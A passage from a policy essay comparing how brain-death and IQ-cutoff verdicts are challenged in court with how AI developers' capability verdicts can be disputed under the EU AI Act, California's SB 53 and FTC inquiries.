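The record so far is short and mixed. METR thought Anthropic's February argument was too weak and suggested a less reassuring description of the August figure. Both faults favoured the company. But Anthropic also put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 before it had shown that the model needed them. On 10 November, it stated in its amended prospectus that it had met its research threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Investors can sue companies that leave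 known risks out of a prospectus, and some may like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its own research. Anthropic therefore had reasons both to announce that it had met the threshold and to delay doing so, which makes the announcement weaker evidence of impartiality than it first appears.

The best evidence against capture would come from a second group of evaluators with no ties to the developer, such as members of the EU's scientific panel on AI. They would see the same unredacted data and reach a verdict before learning the company's, as the two clinicians did in the DSM-5 field trials. If the two verdicts usually matched on close calls, it would be hard to argue that the developer's interests had decided them.

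## How can a committee's definition or verdict be challenged?

A second group of evaluators might show that a developer had misjudged its model, but someone would still need the power to change the verdict. Critics in the earlier cases had very different amounts of this power. Psychiatrists who disliked the 1973 decision on homosexuality could force a vote of the whole membership, whereas the astronomers who signed a petition against the new definition of a planet had no way to make the IAU reconsider.

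A critic can object to the definition itself or only to how someone applied it in one case. A court can usually correct a mistake in one case without affecting others. But if it finds that the usual test doesn't meet the legal criterion, every earlier verdict based on that test comes into doubt. The Nevada Supreme Court came close to finding this in 2015.

### Aden Hailu and the Nevada statute

In April 2015 Aden Hailu, a 20-year-old student, went to St. Mary's hospital in Reno with abdominal pain. During exploratory surgery her brain did not get enough oxygen, and she never woke up. Three EEGs that month showed brain activity. In late May she made no attempt to breathe during an apnea test. The hospital told her father, Fanuel Gebreyes, that it would turn off the ventilator, and he went to court to stop it.

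The trial judge considered whether the doctors had followed the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines. They had, and a doctor who testified for the father conceded that Hailu met them, so the judge ruled for the hospital. The Nevada Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Guardianship of the Person and Estate of Aden Hailu* (2015). Nevada had adopted the UDDA, which requires the loss of all functions of the entire brain, and the judge had not considered whether the guidelines test for that.

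The justices found two gaps in the hospital's case. Nevada's act required judges to keep the law uniform among the states that had adopted the UDDA, but the hospital had not shown that those states accepted the guidelines. The only document it cited was a report by the New Jersey Law Revision Commission (2013), which explained that the commission had decided against adopting the guidelines because they were not uniformly accepted. The hospital's experts also never discussed whether the guidelines measure every function of the brain. The court cited research suggesting that they don't, because the hypothalamus often keeps releasing hormones in patients who meet the guidelines.

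The evidence against the guidelines was thin too. The father's expert, a specialist in internal medicine, testified that a patient could meet them with only the cortex out of action, even if lower parts of the brain still worked. This is almost backwards, since most of the examination tests the brainstem. The court called the record on this point "wholly undeveloped" and did not decide whether Hailu was alive. (It also called the Academy the "American Association of Neurology".)

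Thumma and colleagues, who led the attempt to revise the Uniform Determination of Death Act, think litigation over brain death should be a last resort because it is slow and judges generally lack medical expertise. Hailu's case supports both complaints. But whether a medical test satisfies a statute is partly a legal question, so doctors can't settle it by agreeing among themselves.

After the ruling, the hospital asked to do new brain-wave tests, and the trial judge scheduled hearings for late December and January, according to Fox News' *Questions raised by Nevada court over life support*. Hailu died in January 2016 while the case was still pending (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Nevada adopts national brain death guidelines under bill*), and no court had answered either question.

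Legislators then answered the first one themselves. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 424* (2017) made the Academy's guidelines the legal test for adults and deleted the clause about uniformity, on which the court's first question had depended. It also stated that doctors don't need the family's consent to determine brain death, and it required hospitals to warn families that they might have to pay for continued support. (*Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* adds that Nevada requires hospitals to withdraw treatment within 24 hours, but the bill as enacted contains no such rule.)

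Nevada's legislature kept the words "all functions of the person's entire brain" in its definition of death, so a family could still argue that a patient with a working hypothalamus is legally alive. But a judge who agreed would have to rule that the test the legislature prescribed doesn't meet that definition. Although Gebreyes won his appeal, later families in Nevada have fewer grounds for bringing one.

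### Jahi McMath

In 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain dead after complications from sleep apnea surgery. Her parents objected because their Christian faith held that a person is alive until the heart stops. *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* recounts that Judge Evelio Grillo ruled that she was dead under California law but let the hospital release her body to the coroner while still on a ventilator. Her family then took her to New Jersey, where she stayed on life support until 2018.

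McMath's parents had challenged the definition, and the neurologist Alan Shewmon later challenged the verdict. He argued that McMath had regained minimal consciousness and had never been brain dead. He thought the blood flow to her brain had been too low for doctors to detect but enough for the brain to partly recover. *When does life end?* calls the case contested and says nobody has proved beyond doubt that consciousness has ever returned after a diagnosis of brain death.

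The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope thinks that McMath's doctors examined her properly but that the guidelines were not good enough to establish the loss of all brain function. If he and Shewmon are right, an appeal that only checked whether the doctors had followed the procedure would have missed the mistake.

Some families try to stop the examination, and courts have disagreed about whether they can. According to *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, a court in Virginia held that doctors don't need consent for the apnea test, while courts in Montana and Kansas held that they do. People who favour requiring consent point out that the patient is legally alive when the examination begins and that the apnea test can harm an injured brain. The Academy replies that requiring consent would let a family prevent doctors from ever finding out whether the patient was dead.

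*Informed consent for the diagnosis of brain death* defends requiring a family's consent to the examination, partly because this rule would keep a single definition of death for everyone. Families could refuse for any reason, religious or not. In practice, though, a patient whose family refused would stay legally alive until the heart stopped, much as in New Jersey.

### New Jersey's exemption

New Jersey lets people with religious objections opt out of being declared dead by brain criteria. Its governor, Thomas Kean, had vetoed the UDDA because it made no allowance for such objections, and the state passed its own act in 1991. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Death not declared in violation of individual's religious beliefs* (2023), doctors may not use brain criteria if they have reason to believe that doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Evidence of those beliefs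 can come from medical records, the family or anyone else who knows what the patient believed. Doctors must then wait until circulation and breathing stop before declaring death.

Insurers can't refuse to pay because of these beliefs. In an earlier case, a court had held that life support for a brain-dead patient was not medical treatment and that the family had to pay for it. The state commission that proposed the act wanted to prevent this from happening again. Without the insurance rule, many families could not afford to use the exemption.

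Few families seem to use the religious exemption. *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases* is based on interviews with 18 of the 53 hospital chaplains and heads of ethics committees whom researchers contacted. Five knew of exemptions at their hospitals, about 30 to 36 over five years, and none knew of a refusal. Three of the five said the patients were Orthodox Jews, and one described them as non-religious, although the law covers only religious beliefs. The true number is probably higher, because hospitals kept no records and about a fifth of the people interviewed had never heard of the exemption. Even five times as many would be only about 35 a year.

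One drawback of exemptions is that whether a patient is legally dead can depend on which state they are in. The UDDA's drafters had wanted to end this situation, but it arose again when McMath's family moved her across the country. Critics also worry that exemptions use up hospital resources, discourage organ donation and make other families doubt that brain death is really death. California and New York keep the definition uniform. They require hospitals to make a reasonable accommodation for objectors, usually some extra time, but the patient remains legally dead, which isn't what objectors want.

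New Jersey can tolerate two definitions of death partly because an exemption mostly affects the patient, the family and whoever pays for the care. A similar exemption for AI developers would make little sense. A company that rejected the official definition of a dangerous model could release a model that met it and harm people who had accepted the definition.

### A score of 71

Judges also have to deal with definitions with exact numbers. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disabilities is cruel and unusual punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court left the states to work out who qualifies. The Court referred to a three-part clinical definition: well below average intellectual functioning, significant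 limitations in everyday skills such as communication and self-care, and onset before the age of 18.

Clinicians measure intellectual functioning with IQ tests, which have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15. The usual threshold is 70, two standard deviations below the average. Florida's courts treated this as a strict cutoff, so a prisoner who scored 71 could not present any other evidence of disability.

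Freddie Lee Hall, whom Florida had sentenced to death for a 1978 murder, had an IQ score of 71, one point above the state's cutoff for intellectual disability. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and a sentencing court had found substantial evidence that he had been disabled all his life. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the cutoff was unconstitutional because it ignored the test's margin of error.

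A person's IQ score can vary with health, practice, the examiner's manner or a few lucky guesses. The standard error of measurement describes the typical size of this variation. If it is 2.5 points, the 95 per cent range for a score of 71 is

71 ± 1.96 × 2.5 = 66.1 to 75.9,

or about 66 to 76. A strict cutoff at 70 therefore claims more precision than the test has.

Someone who scores 71 has about a 23 per cent chance of having a true score of 70 or less, but Florida's rule treated that chance as zero. The chance would be about 34 per cent if all true scores were equally common. It is lower because very low scores are rare in the general population, so a person who scores 71 is a little more likely to have scored below their true score than above it.

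The cutoff also worked badly for people exactly on the line, because someone with a true score of 70 would score above 70 about half the time and lose the right to present other evidence. With a cutoff of 75, this would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. Hall didn't object to states that used a strict cutoff of 75 or more, and the justices held that a prisoner who scores 75 or below must be allowed to show difficulties in everyday life. The score is then used to decide who gets a fuller hearing, much as a compute threshold can be used to decide which AI models need closer examination.

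### From one score to five

Bobby Moore's case in Texas shows that a court can have its definition of intellectual disability rejected and still reach the same verdict. Moore's six accepted IQ scores averaged 70.66. The state's highest criminal court narrowed the range of error and decided that he was not disabled, relying on what he could do and how he behaved in prison. The US Supreme Court rejected this approach in 2017, but the Texas court reconsidered the case and reached the same decision. In 2019 the justices found that it had repeated many of the same mistakes, and they concluded for themselves that Moore was intellectually disabled.

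Neither ruling settled how to judge someone with several scores just above the line. Joseph Clifton Smith, on death row in Alabama for murder, had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, and whether he counts as below the line depends on how one combines them.

| Method | Result | 70 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the error range around the lowest score | 69 | Yes |
| Lowest score | 72 | No |
| Median | 74 | No |
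| Average | 74.6 | No |
| Highest score | 78 | No |

The method at the top of the table has a statistical fault because it relies on the lowest of five scores. With a standard error of 2.5, the lowest score will on average be about 2.9 points below the person's true score. Averaging the scores reduces the error. If the errors in the five tests are independent, the 95 per cent range for Smith's average is about 72.4 to 76.8, entirely above 70. But the errors may not be independent, because a flaw in the tests or in how examiners give them can push every score in the same direction.

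Even a true score of 74 would not rule out a disability, because clinicians can diagnose one in somebody who scores slightly above 70 but has severe problems in daily life. Smith did mathematics at kindergarten level and read at fourth-grade level at the time of his crime, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. The federal trial judge called it a close case, looked at the evidence about Smith's everyday skills and found that he was disabled. An appeals court agreed, and said it had considered all the scores together with the expert testimony.

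In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should treat multiple IQ scores, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the appeal without an answer. This left in place the ruling that Alabama may not execute Smith. The justices split 5–4, according to Dwyer (2026) in *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution*. In a concurring opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that even Alabama did not claim there was a single correct formula, and that the lower courts had not examined the methods the state now suggested. Justice Samuel Alito objected that judges needed workable rules. He called relying on the lower end of the lowest score's error range "flagrantly unsound", though the appeals court had denied doing so.

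Anthropic's threshold for automated research raises the same difficulty, because METR's different analyses of the company's progress gave results on both sides of it.

### Who can challenge a verdict on an AI model?

In the European Union, a developer has a clear way to dispute a finding that its model poses systemic risk. When a model passes the AI Act's compute threshold, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue in the notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its characteristics, but the Commission can reject that argument. If the Commission itself designated the model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. Developers can also go to the EU's courts.

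A finding that a model is safe, or the absence of any finding, is harder to challenge. The AI Act relies mainly on a scientific panel of independent experts to do this. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, which is important because most of the evidence is private.

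The Commission selects up to 60 panel members for their scientific or technical expertise. They must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions from anyone. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they also exclude people who work at the leading companies and know the newest models best. The panel can raise an alert, but the Commission decides what to do about it, and the panel can't overrule a developer.

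Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission's AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. Members of the public can complain to a national authority about breaches of the Act, but the Commission, not those authorities, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can challenge how a large developer applied its thresholds, but the law gives no way to argue that the thresholds are too high. Violations include failing to report a serious incident, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. A company that follows a weak framework does not violate this last requirement. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

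SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the developer is creating a substantial danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Protecting these employees could matter more than the fines, because they can see evidence that outsiders can't. But the protection doesn't cover others who might notice a problem, such as an engineer with no responsibility for safety.

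Under California's SB 53, anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a person who files one can't find out what others have reported. Members of the public also can't sue a developer under SB 53 for misjudging its model.

The most visible official challenge so far has come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under consumer protection law that predates these AI rules. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas in October and that its inquiry began over the summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

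Unlike METR and the other outside evaluators, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. But it is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices. It could find that a company misled customers about its safeguards without deciding whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. A company could also describe a badly chosen threshold without deceiving anyone.

### What a mistake costs

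Wrongly declaring a patient dead harms the patient, and the harm is irreversible once doctors have withdrawn support or removed organs. Wrongly treating a dead patient as alive does less harm, though the family may spend weeks hoping for a recovery and another patient may need the bed. The IAU could reverse a mistake about Pluto at its next assembly, and the main consequence would be having to replace textbooks.

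A wrong safety clearance for an AI model can harm people who never used it and had no say in the decision. A company that runs the model on its own computers can later switch it off or add filters, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies. Switching off the model also doesn't remove a weapon that someone has already made with its help. If a company or regulator restricts a harmless model, users lose a useful tool and the developer loses income until the restriction ends.

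Courts usually try to prevent irreversible steps during an appeal. The Nevada Supreme Court ordered St. Mary's to keep Hailu on life support until it ruled, and Smith stayed alive while judges argued over his scores. But if a company has already released an AI model, waiting can allow irreversible harm, because people can keep using the model during the dispute.

### Where disputes are likely to go

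The court cases suggest that if AI definitions are vague, people will go to court to find out what the words mean. A phrase such as "meaningful" help to novices is as open to this as "accepted medical standards" was. The cases also suggest that exact numbers will lead to arguments about measurement error and exceptions, as happened with IQ. For compute thresholds, developers could argue about which calculations to count. If a company keeps its criteria or evidence secret, critics will have no basis for a challenge.

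The Hailu case fits this prediction only in part. "Accepted medical standards" was vague, but "all functions of the entire brain" was fairly exact, and much of the hospital's difficulty arose because its test might not measure all those functions. Exact wording can therefore also lead to a court challenge if people don't follow it.

Secrecy doesn't fully protect a definition or verdict from challenge either. An employee can report what outsiders can't see, and a regulator can demand documents. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed, but it made the 2019 contract's definition of AGI public. But people without inside knowledge or legal powers mostly won't be able to challenge a secret verdict.

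### The case against appeals

Appeals can take months or years, and some dangers need a faster response. Hailu spent about seven months on a ventilator after the hospital first planned to turn it off. Hall filed his claim of intellectual disability in 2004, waited more than five years for a hearing and won in the Supreme Court in 2014. Smith's case lasted 28 years, from his conviction to the dismissal of Alabama's appeal. An AI developer may release several new models during one ordinary lawsuit.

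A developer with good lawyers could use the delay to keep selling a dangerous model, and a company's opponents could file repeated complaints to hold up a harmless model. The AI Act partly limits both problems. Developers must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and only the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert, and it must give reasons.

When a model might do irreversible harm, a regulator could restrict it first and hear the appeal afterwards. The developer would object that it was losing customers to competitors before anyone had proved the model dangerous, and a regulator could misuse this power. Both are good reasons to require written grounds for the restriction and a decision on the appeal within weeks. If the appeal took two years, the developer would probably have replaced the model before it won, so the restriction would in effect have been permanent.
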